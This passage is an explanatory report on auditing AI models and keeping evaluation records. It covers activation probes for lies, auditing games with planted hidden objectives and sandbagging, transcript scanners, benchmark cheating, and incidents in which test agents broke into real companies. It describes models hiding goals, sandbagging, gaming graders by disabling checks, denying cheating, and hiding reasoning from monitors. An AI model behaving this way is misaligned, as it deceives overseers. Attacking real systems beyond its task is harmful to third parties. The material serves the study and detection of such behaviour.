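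When probes saw only the classifier's yes/no answer, AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of how much data or compute they had. Adding the raw score raised AUROC by 0.08 on average, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, plausibly because it retains details of the input that later layers have lost. With all of this access, the average was still only about 0.69, but it includes probes trained on a single query per classifier. Beyond about 100 queries, more data made little difference.

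The result depends on how well the hypothetical developer cheats. Goyal and colleagues chose each substitute input so that the classifier was about as confident on it as on the real one. When they instead used the nearest input with the opposite answer, a cruder swap, the raw score alone was enough for near-perfect detection. An auditor with the weights would not need a probe, because it could rerun the query and compare the results.

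### Lies by four language models

The third task is the closest to a real audit. Goyal and colleagues used four openly downloadable language models: Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (27 billion), Llama 3.3 (70 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion). For each model, they took 5,000 to 5,400 transcripts from Liars' Bench, a public dataset of honest and dishonest replies. A user asks whether a simple statement is true, such as "Bishkek is the name of a city", and the system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right.

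Nobody had saved activations when the models wrote these replies, so the researchers recomputed them from the stored text. This took 2.4 GPU-hours for about 20,800 short transcripts.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that only "the first hidden layer" of access is crucial for catching lies. They count back from the output, so this layer is near the end of the model, 97% of the way through (layer 78 of 80 in Llama and Qwen). Access to it raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each earlier layer added 0.01 or less. In the manipulation task, however, they also call the layer nearest the input the first hidden layer, so someone who confused the two would ask a developer for activations from the wrong end of the network.

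A layer near the output also takes little storage if its activations are averaged over the whole reply, as the researchers did for the probe. For Llama, that average takes about 16 KB per reply, while all 80 layers take 1.3 MB per token. However, an average cannot show where in a long reply something changed, and the replies in this experiment were only a sentence or two.

Using more compute barely improved the results. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger scored at most 0.035 higher, and logistic regression, a standard statistical method with no hidden layers, did about as well as the best neural network.

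### An exchange rate between access and data

The table gives average AUROC for the largest probe. Every column includes the reply text and a summary of its word probabilities.

| Model | 100 transcripts, no hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layer | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.691 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
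| Gemma | 0.788 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama | 0.728 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen | 0.701 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

The Gemma results illustrate what Goyal and colleagues call an exchange rate. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers scores 0.932, while one with 100 transcripts and access to a single hidden layer scores 0.930. If the developer refuses to share activations, the auditor could ask for 2,900 more transcripts instead and score just as well on this test.

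Averaged over the four models, the extra transcripts help slightly less than the hidden layer, at 0.90 against 0.92, but the comparison varies by model. The extra transcripts help more than the hidden layer on Mistral, while on Qwen 3,000 transcripts do not come close to replacing it. An access rule based only on tests of Gemma would be badly wrong for Qwen.

The transcripts in this trade are also labelled. Labelling a reply as a lie required first establishing what the model believed, by asking it the same thing under neutral conditions. A developer that hands over 2,900 unlabelled transcripts is therefore offering much less. But the additional transcripts mostly repeated statements already in the set, so more varied ones might have been more useful than the table indicates.

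A detector with an excellent AUROC can still be a poor search tool when lies are rare. In this dataset, roughly half the replies were lies. A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 might catch 95% of lies while wrongly flagging 5% of honest replies. If one reply in 1,000 were a lie, only about one flag in 54 would be correct, and someone would have to read the flagged transcripts to find it.

### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

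An auditor of a new model will rarely have labelled examples of exactly the lies it tells. Goyal and colleagues therefore tried the same probes, without retraining, on three other kinds of lie:

- denying knowledge of an answer to a user who has stated a harmful purpose
- picking a wrong option in a multiple-choice question under the same pressure
- claiming the opposite of the model's usual description of itself

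Average AUROC with the most data and every layer fell from 0.99 to 0.67. More access still helped detect some of these lies. Going from reply text to full access raised AUROC from 0.63 to 0.87 for Qwen's denied knowledge and from 0.65 to 0.79 for Gemma's false self-descriptions.

For the wrong options, more access did not improve the probe's results. On Llama, its score fell from 0.57 with word probabilities to 0.49 with all the hidden layers, which is no better than guessing. On Mistral it fell from 0.56 to 0.47, and on Qwen it barely changed. For probes that used hidden layers, increasing the training data from 100 to 3,000 transcripts also lowered accuracy on unfamiliar lies, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes overfitted, meaning they learned details peculiar to the lies in their training examples.

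One such detail may be the instruction to lie. The researchers left the system prompt out of the text they gave the probe but included it when they recomputed the activations. They acknowledge that what the probe learned may partly reflect that prompt. If so, some of the benefit of the hidden layer came from recovering a sentence that an auditor with the complete transcript could have read.

### The 2025 auditing game

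A probe classifies one reply at a time, whereas human auditors have to work out for themselves what is wrong with a model. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which one team builds a fault into a model and other teams look for it.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, working with Anthropic, ran such a game with four teams. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found its hidden objective. The fourth, which could only use an API (an interface for sending prompts and receiving replies), did not. The methods that worked included unusual prompts, searches of the training data, and interpretability tools, which try to make sense of activations.

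The model's objective was to please its reward model, a program that scores answers during training in place of human raters. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers instilled this objective. They trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films. They then trained it to exploit most of these quirks and to hide that it was doing so. One supposed quirk was that reward models give lower scores to any answer that admits to such flaws, which made concealment part of the objective.

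The game is weak evidence that access to activations in particular improves an audit, though it is often cited as evidence for white-box access. The API team lacked the training data as well as the weights, and the training data included documents about the quirks the model was exploiting. There were also only four teams. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be the API team.

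Anthropic later reran the game with an AI agent as the auditor, which can play many times without remembering the answer (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, July 2025). The agent won 13% of the time. The rate rose to 42% when many copies worked in parallel and another process combined their findings. The agent's most important tools were interpretability and a search engine for the training data. However, Anthropic tested the agent on the same game it had used to develop it.

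In December 2025 Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 and released it publicly. Marks and colleagues had got hints about the quirks in 11.4% of samples by prompting their model to continue a third-person description of an assistant's behaviour, and in 1.2% by prompting it to write the user's next message. In the replication, both rates were close to zero. Sheshadri and colleagues did find a pattern in the activations that appeared whenever the model exploited a quirk, but they were unsure whether it would have led anyone to the objective, and they did not repeat the comparison between teams.

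### When prompting beats activations

A larger test, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), produced quite different results. It used 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a preference for Russia's interests, and each trained not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

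With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. It used a second AI model to write many varied text openings, had the target model continue them, and returned all the results. The white-box tools helped on the easiest models, where the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest models, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

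In one case, the agent was looking for a bias against AI regulation. With chat alone, it found the bias in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features people can often interpret, surfaced features about regulation and raised this to 8. But with each of two of the prompting tools, the agent found the bias in 15 runs.

In another case, the autoencoder identified features related to competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent ignored this evidence and kept asking general questions about puzzles. It is therefore hard to tell from these success rates how much useful information the activations contained. The results may change with a better agent, since this one ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

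The prompting tools also need more than chat access, because the agent had to be able to write the start of the model's reply or send raw text without the usual division into user and assistant turns. *AuditBench* is therefore evidence for giving auditors these controls, which developers can grant without revealing activations.

### The context given to an automated auditor

Developers could also help auditors by giving them transcripts of the model's past activity. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Audit tools of the trade* using Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model audits another. The auditor invents a scenario and plays the user and the computer system, while the target responds. A panel of three other models then scores the target's behaviour from 1 to 10.

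The researchers compared audits in which the auditor received no extra material, a real codebase as inspiration for its scenarios, or real transcripts of the target taking a related benchmark. The transcripts came from tests, not conversations with users. The largest effects were on reward hacking, which here means using an unintended workaround on a coding task that is impossible to do properly. Each score in the table is an average over about 20 audits.

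| Auditor and target | Nothing extra | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

The follow-up weakens the case for sharing transcripts. The auditor had also received the abstract of the benchmark's paper, to explain what the transcripts were. When Slater and colleagues supplied the abstract without the transcripts, most of the increase remained, so the auditor had apparently learned what kind of trap to set mostly from the abstract. With scenario instructions from a different study of reward hacking, the benefit of transcripts disappeared under the same scoring. Neither transcripts nor the codebase had a consistent effect on the two other behaviours, sycophancy and compliance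 with harmful instructions.

The experiment tested one simple way of presenting transcripts to an AI auditor, and Slater and colleagues still expect better formats to help. It provides little evidence about human investigators. But it shows that the same target can score 1.3 or 9.1 depending on what its auditor has read, so an audit score means little without a record of the auditor's model, instructions and materials. Retention policies should cover these records too.

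### Line-ups that include innocent models

When every model in a test has a fault, an auditor isn't penalized for being too suspicious. Two later games added harmless models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning they hid how capable they were. The other three were harmless but had odd behaviors meant to distract the auditors.

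The auditors spent up to 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and probes on the models' activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. The probes pointed to one of the sandbaggers but also gave false alarms, and the auditors could not tell which readings to trust. In a second phase of up to 80 person-hours, the auditors could also train the models. They then classified two of the five correctly, still slightly below what coin flips would give on average. Training on one correct example was enough to bring out the sandbaggers' hidden ability, though it sometimes improved harmless models as well. Like steering, training requires access to the model itself, which stored records cannot replace.

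Anthropic's own test went much better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human researcher used its results to classify all five models correctly within two hours. The auditor's summary and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The researcher found the evidence against the other two by reading the individual transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. But the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal themselves, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotage.

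In all of these games the researchers planted the fault, and it is unclear which way that biases the results. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training leaves readable traces inside a model, which may make a planted behaviour easier to find than one that emerged by itself. Taylor and colleagues note that their models had learned to underperform without reasoning about it, so auditors had no incriminating chain of thought to read. A model that did reason about its strategy might be easier to catch, or harder to catch if it adapted to the auditor.

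The auditors also knew that there was probably something to find, and in the sandbagging game they knew what kind of thing it was. Investigators of a real incident have no known answer to check against, whether they are reading transcripts or activations, and may start with the wrong suspicion. The closest test to that situation was when Goyal and colleagues tried probes on unfamiliar lies, and the hidden layers were least dependable in that test.

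## Studies of what transcripts show that scores miss

Evaluators also hold transcripts from thousands of ordinary test runs in which, unlike in auditing games, nobody planted a fault. Several groups have gone back through theirs to check whether the scores measured what people assumed, and often they did not. Agents failed some tasks because they refused to attempt them, and passed others by looking up the answer. How often this happens is harder to establish, because each estimate depends on the program used to search the transcripts and on how carefully people checked that program.

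### From a question to an error rate

Dubois and colleagues built their April 2026 guide around Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for searching transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, developed the tool with Meridian Labs. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) contributed some of its practices to the guide, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

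The guide's running example uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles in which the agent must find a hidden string called a flag. Ten attempts at each puzzle gave 400 runs, and the scores were lower than the researchers expected. Condensed a little, the method is:

1. Define the question. "Can I trust this evaluation?" is too vague to search for. After reading some transcripts, the researchers narrowed it to how often agents refused the task.
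2. Select the runs. They removed incomplete ones and checked that every model had the same number. For reading by hand, the guide suggests picking odd cases, such as passes that took very few steps, or agents that solved a hard task and failed an easy one.
3. Write a scanner, a program that looks for the pattern. Keywords missed too many refusals, so the researchers gave a language model written definitions of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. The prompt has to make clear that the job is grading, because some scanners started solving the puzzle themselves. Scanners also sometimes report things that are not in the transcript, so the guide advises making them cite the passage.
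4. Check the scanner against human labels. The sample should include runs that the scanner did not flag.
5. Report the error rates. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that the scanner flagged. The F1 score combines the two, with 1.0 as a perfect result.

On 400 validation runs, the guide's own scanner reached an F1 of 0.998 for telling refusals from non-refusals and chose the right category 99.0% of the time. These scores are high, but refusals are fairly easy to identify, and a single researcher supplied the labels. The guide also says that a scanner needs to be checked again whenever its underlying model changes, yet its description of this validation names both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model produced the scores.

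Other teams use several models so that each can catch the others' mistakes. CAISI (2025) had three models score each transcript and averaged their confidence. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from August 2026, had Claude Fable draft the definitions, tried them on 100 random runs and compared the results with a small hand-labelled set. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from a different company, then challenged the flagged cases.

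### Failures that had little to do with skill

AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes an early study of 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which attempted 71 hacking tasks ten times. The models dated from February 2024 to May 2025 and came from two developers. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (Wynne and Ududec, 2025) does not name the developers. Many of the transcripts had more than 10,000 words. If the average was 10,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 4,260 hours to read them all, or two years of full-time work. Reading a small sample would be quicker, but CAISI warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating.

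One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. Several gave up easily on difficult tasks. In about 30% of their messages, they said in effect that the task was unsolvable with the information provided. AISI had told the agents to call a tool on every turn, but two did so less than half the time.

A pass rate counts all of these as failures. An evaluator who wants to know how useful a model would be to a criminal hacker needs to separate them, because a hacker who gets around the refusals can use whatever skill the model has on the refused tasks. Suppose an agent passes 45 of 100 runs and refuses in ten. It passed half of the 90 runs in which it tried the task, but the transcripts can't show whether it would have passed half of the other ten, since a refusal contains no work to judge. The evaluator would have to run those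 tasks again on a version of the model that refuses less.

### Passes that came from shortcuts

CAISI searched logs that it had collected for other purposes. It looked for solution contamination, where an agent gets information it should not have, and for grader gaming, where an agent satisfies the automatic grader without doing the task.

On Cybench, the search found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a puzzle using a flag or walkthrough from the web, and one in which o3 did. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real bugs in open-source software, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the code that already had the fix. o4-mini passed five of the 498 tasks by fitting its code to the tests, in one case by disabling the check that was failing. On CVE-Bench, where agents must exploit a specific known flaw in a server, GPT-4o was supposed to send the server into an infinite loop but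 instead sent it endless random data until it stopped responding.

People confirmed each of these successful cases, although the scanner may have missed others. Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and no guess worked.

CAISI thought of one of these searches only because users of SWE-bench Verified had reported that agents could see future fixes in a project's git history, the record of changes to its code. CAISI searched its stored logs and found that Claude Opus 4 had looked at some later changes, but never at the official fix for the bug it was working on.

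Later studies found far more cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three prompts and audited each of the 1,518 transcripts. With no instruction against cheating, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% of runs passed without cheating. AISI also tested five newer models, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for each.

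| Study | Runs examined | Cheating found |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Stored Cybench logs | 0.3% of runs, as Kouremetis reports it |
| Kouremetis | 506 runs with no instruction against cheating | 15.4% of runs, or 37.1% of passes |
| AISI, as reported by The Decoder | 475 runs for each of five models | 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, depending on the model |

Some of the gap arises because 37.1% is a share of passes and 0.3% is a share of all runs. On the same basis, Kouremetis's figure is still about fifty times CAISI's. Newer models and a closer reading probably both contributed to the remaining gap. Applying Kouremetis's audit to CAISI's old logs would help separate the two effects, if CAISI has kept the logs.

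Under the strictest prompt against cheating, Kouremetis's measure of models' tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating. Asking models about it afterwards was also unreliable. In AISI's tests, they admitted to cheating and called it wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026).

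Published scores rarely account for cheating. *Every Model Cheats* reports that Anthropic excluded cheated runs from Claude Opus 4.7's software engineering scores but did not audit its cybersecurity scores in the same way, and that OpenAI and xAI published cybersecurity scores for recent models without adjusting for cheating.

### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks. An evaluator searches the stored transcripts and finds that 15 of the passes came from shortcuts, such as downloading a published solution. If those 15 count as failures, the corrected rate is:

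(60 − 15) / 100 = 45%

The evaluator could also exclude the 15 runs, which gives 45 / 85, or about 53%. The lower figure assumes that the agent would have failed all 15 tasks without the shortcut, and the higher figure assumes that it would have done as well on them as on the rest. Kouremetis's solve rate follows the first method. An evaluator should say which method they used, and could measure how the agent does without the shortcut by closing the loopholes and rerunning the 15 tasks.

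Neither calculation is possible from the score alone. A pass rate of 60% is consistent with any honest rate from 0% to 60%. A list of passed tasks would not help, because honest passes and shortcuts are both recorded as passes. The evaluator also cannot apply a standard discount from another study, because the effect of cheating varies between models. In Kouremetis's baseline runs, one model did not cheat at all, while cheating inflated some models' scores by as much as five times.

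### Three ways that pass rates mislead

Cheating is part of a wider problem. Kirgis and colleagues collected examples from published investigations and from hundreds of logs they read themselves, and they argue that pass rates are misleading in three ways.

A score may misstate what an agent can do. Some web agents that were supposed to answer questions by researching online found the test's dataset on the file-sharing site Hugging Face and copied the answers. Scores that are too low are also common. CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, accepted too narrow a range of numbers and so understated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%. Researchers at the nonprofit Transluce raised an agent's performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing software packages.

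Even an accurate score may not predict whether the agent is useful. METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench, often because the code was poor or didn't follow the project's standards.

A good score may also hide dangerous behavior. In one evaluation, agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. In another, o3 tried and failed to find a solution that had leaked into a file's metadata, so the attempt did not affect its score.

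How much evidence an evaluator needs depends on what they are investigating. One confirmed case of an agent deleting a database may be enough to stop a deployment, so the scanner should miss as few cases as possible, and people can weed out the false alarms. To show that cheating inflated a score, an evaluator needs to count the passing runs that involved cheating, since cheating in a failed run doesn't raise the score.

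One objection is that the language models reading the transcripts also make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing the task, but their figures only partly support this. When they searched for faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline, GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 tasks, but their manual review agreed with only 23 of those flags. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, of which 24 were right. The models found nearly all of the 25 faulty tasks, but discarding every task GPT-5 flagged would have removed 12 sound ones. Human review is also imperfect. A separate team at Amazon had checked the same benchmark, and its verdicts matched the manual review by Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of the 50 tasks.

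### A public set of labelled transcripts

Evaluators can measure a scanner's errors only if they have transcripts with reliable labels, and few such collections are public. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), an attempt to fill this gap, contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on software and research tasks. Contractors and METR staff reviewed 2,690 of them and found problem behaviour in 1,676. METR presumes that the other 8,229 are harmless but expects about 6% of those labels, or nearly 500, to be wrong.

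On the reviewed transcripts, the best scanners caught 80% to 90% of the problem runs when set to wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. In the example of the 60 passes, such a scanner would find 12 or 13 of the 15 shortcuts and wrongly flag about two honest passes. Once a person had discarded the false alarms, the corrected rate would be 47% or 48%. This kind of correction tends to leave the score slightly too high because the scanner misses some shortcuts.

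Scanners needed the chain of thought to detect sandbagging, but it made little difference for detecting reward hacking. METR suspects this is because reward hacking shows up in the agent's code, while sandbagging may leave no sign outside the agent's reasoning.

Real misconduct may be harder to spot than these results suggest. The collection has only 103 examples of reward hacking that arose without prompting. In another 1,505 runs, METR instructed the model to misbehave, and the misbehavior was often obvious. The instructed models also kept mentioning their instructions, so METR had Claude Sonnet 4 edit those mentions out of the reasoning. METR spot-checked a hundred edited runs and found no mistakes, but a researcher would still need the originals to know exactly what the models wrote.

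### Why evaluators hold logs back

METR published 7,179 of the transcripts, all from tasks that were already public, and invited researchers to request the full set by email. A transcript of a successful run contains the question and a working solution, so if it enters a later model's training data, it compromises the task as a test just as a leaked answer key would.

Published logs can also spoil a test even if no model is trained on them. Agents with web access already find puzzle write-ups and copied datasets during evaluations, and a page of successful transcripts would help them even more. METR hosts its public transcripts on Hugging Face, the same site where Kirgis and colleagues' web agents found their answers.

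Log size is another, smaller obstacle. An agent's software typically sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, and some log formats save every request in full. A 100-step run that grows steadily to 100,000 tokens would then take up about 5 million tokens, or 20 MB, instead of 0.4 MB. Storing each message once avoids most of this. Having a language model read the logs usually costs more than storing them.

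Evaluators have several ways to share logs with less risk:

- Gated download. Researchers apply for the files, as with METR's full set. Kirgis and colleagues recommend gated access together with anonymisation, which would also address concerns about privacy and trade secrets.
- Encryption. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that compares agents across many tests, encrypts the logs it publishes and provides a tool to decrypt them. This keeps readable answers out of automated web scrapes, but it would not stop a determined person, or an agent that could find and run the tool.
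- Release after a test is retired. LiveBench, a benchmark that regularly replaces its questions, holds back the newest ones and publishes older ones. Evaluators could treat transcripts in the same way. Outsiders would then be checking scores for models that few people still use, and someone would have to keep the logs until the release date.

Some benchmarks, such as SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, have begun publishing logs alongside their results despite the risk. This seems reasonable where the questions and solutions are already public, since the logs then reveal little new information.

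### Less reasoning on the page

Transcripts are also becoming less informative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models easier to monitor are weakening. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some are weakening faster than they expected. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). AISI gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use.

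A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of what influenced its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that in a 2025 Anthropic experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer. Showing a scanner more reasoning can also make it less accurate. In a simulated security test that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra read records of violations by a related model, GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI did not explain the drop in detection or say how many records the comparison included. Plausible justifications in the reasoning may have led the scanner to treat violations as acceptable. METR's scanners were better at detecting sandbagging when they saw the reasoning, so evaluators probably need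 to test each scanner with and without it.

The loss of written reasoning matters less for catching cheating, because looking up an answer or disabling a test usually takes a tool call, which stays in the log even if the model writes little. But a model can sandbag, or deliberately give a wrong answer, without a tool call, and METR already thinks some sandbagging is undetectable from transcripts. An evaluator could still recompute the activations and examine them with probes, but probes did poorly on unfamiliar kinds of lies.

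## Incident investigations that relied on stored records

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into real organisations' computer systems. Both companies had kept transcripts of the runs, and much of what the public knows about the break-ins comes from people who later read them. Anthropic searched its archive repeatedly and changed its conclusion while doing so. OpenAI let three outside researchers study part of its archive on its premises.

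### Anthropic's searches of its archive

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, the file-sharing site. Two days later, Anthropic began looking for similar cases in its own stored evaluations, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Staff reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. They found suspicious transcripts on the first day and stopped all cyber evaluations. By the end of the second day, they had identified three incidents.

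All three incidents occurred in exercises from Irregular, a company that builds evaluations for Anthropic. The agent had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden string. According to the prompt, the agent had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompt also set no limits on where the agent could look. The table includes a fourth incident, which the July search missed.

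| Model | What the agent did | When Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target and took data from it | July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the agent used credentials that leaked from one of them | July |
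| An internal research model | Looked for other targets after its own went offline, and broke into an unrelated company's system | July |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into a third party's machine after trying and failing to end the task | August |

The July incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 4% chance of including one of them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had until then generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions, so without the stored transcripts, quite possibly nobody would have discovered them.

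To save time, Anthropic had used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts for the July search. While later assembling files to share with METR, staff came across a set of runs with internet access that the search had missed. The set contained the Opus 4.6 incident, which dated from January. Anthropic discovered that incident in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The incident therefore went unnoticed for between 182 days (31 January to 1 August) and 242 days (1 January to 31 August). A rule that deleted evaluation transcripts after 180 days would have erased this one before staff found it. The earliest of the incidents found in July dated from April, so a 90-day rule might have erased that transcript too.

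Anthropic had kept the transcripts, but for a while it did not know it had some of them. It would have helped to have an index of every set of evaluation runs, with the dates, model version, partner who built it and file location. An "internet access" column would have to be filled in from network equipment records, because everyone believed the runs had no access, and staff working from the intended settings would have entered "no".

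After the August discovery, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many evaluations that had nothing to do with hacking, training runs, and logs of agents that other agents had started. The search had two stages:

1. A scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of the total.
2. Claude read the flagged transcripts and picked out the worrying ones.

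Without the initial scan, Claude would have had to read 52 times as much text. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is some evidence that the search was thorough, but one that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four 6% of the time (0.5⁴), and the people who designed this search already knew what those four looked like. The scan could also miss a run in which the agent reached the internet but no address appeared in the text.

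### From operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model. The models had received false information about their surroundings, and in their chains of thought they repeatedly called the real internet a simulation. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped its attack when it recognised a real company.

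By 31 August Anthropic had added two suspected faults in the models to the operational fault. In September it concluded that the behaviour was misaligned, meaning that the models had not behaved as Anthropic wanted. It named the faults as recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. Anthropic also wrote that in July it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

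Staff reached the new verdict by working longer on transcripts they already had in July, and by using methods that went beyond reading them.

At action 81 of the 1,881-action Mythos 5 run, the model wrote in its chain of thought that the protection on PyPI's sign-up page "smells like the REAL internet". One action later it wrote that uploading a malicious package to the real PyPI would not be okay, and then that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. The text alone does not show whether this was an honest mistake or an excuse.

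Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run in isolation and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies answered "real" for 79% of the results, so the model could recognise the signs of a real system. During the run, its reasoning had clearly treated the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1%. The comparison is slightly unfair because the fresh copies had to answer the question, while the original reasoning did not address it in 27% of cases.

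Staff cut the transcript at many points and inserted a question about whether the model's actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging that they might peaked at about 88% shortly after the model had committed to uploading the package, then fell to about 15% by action 250. Adding a promise to the question that no operator would read the answer raised the share from 13% to 27%.

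**Re-running from an edited transcript** is the most informative of the methods because it tests what would have changed the model's actions. Just before the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, staff inserted stronger evidence that the connection was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added evidence. Only a blunt statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

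Opus 4.7, by contrast, had already described the company as real in its reasoning, and further proof of this did not change its behavior. The model acted against the company in about 69% of unmodified reruns, in 23% when a banner on the company's system said that access was not permitted, and in none when a message from the operator prohibited it. It seems to have erred by never checking whether it had permission.

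Reruns also made July's result much less encouraging. When Anthropic restarted the internal research model from the point where it had recognised a real company, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns, so its original good behaviour may have been luck. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have stopped within 100 actions 43% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰). Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might have continued indefinitely.

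Anthropic used a tool that turns activations into a paragraph of ordinary language. Mythos 5's reasoning referred to a simulation at 234 actions, and at 44 of them (19%) the tool's paragraph described the surroundings as real. Anthropic calls this weak evidence because the tool's output sometimes includes made-up details. The 19% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool describes simulated surroundings as real. A second tool found signs of doubt at 11.6% of positions in sentences about a simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

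The reruns have limits too. The real systems were no longer available, so another Claude model simulated the tool results. Each rerun also started from a transcript that already contained misbehaviour, which may have encouraged more of it. Anthropic relied heavily on AI graders to classify the results and could not check all of them.

A company's investigation of itself invites doubt, but Anthropic's second verdict is more believable because it was worse for the company than the first. Anthropic has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the incident periods and to staff, whom Anthropic will allow to share confidential information. METR's November report on Anthropic is separate and covers AI-assisted research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI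 to speed up its own development?*.

### The checkpoints and fields that made this possible

Anthropic could have done the reading with text alone, but it needed the models for the rest of the investigation. Its staff could question the early version of Opus 4.6 more than six months after the January incident, so they must have kept that checkpoint, even though it was unfinished and Anthropic had since replaced Opus 4.6 several times.

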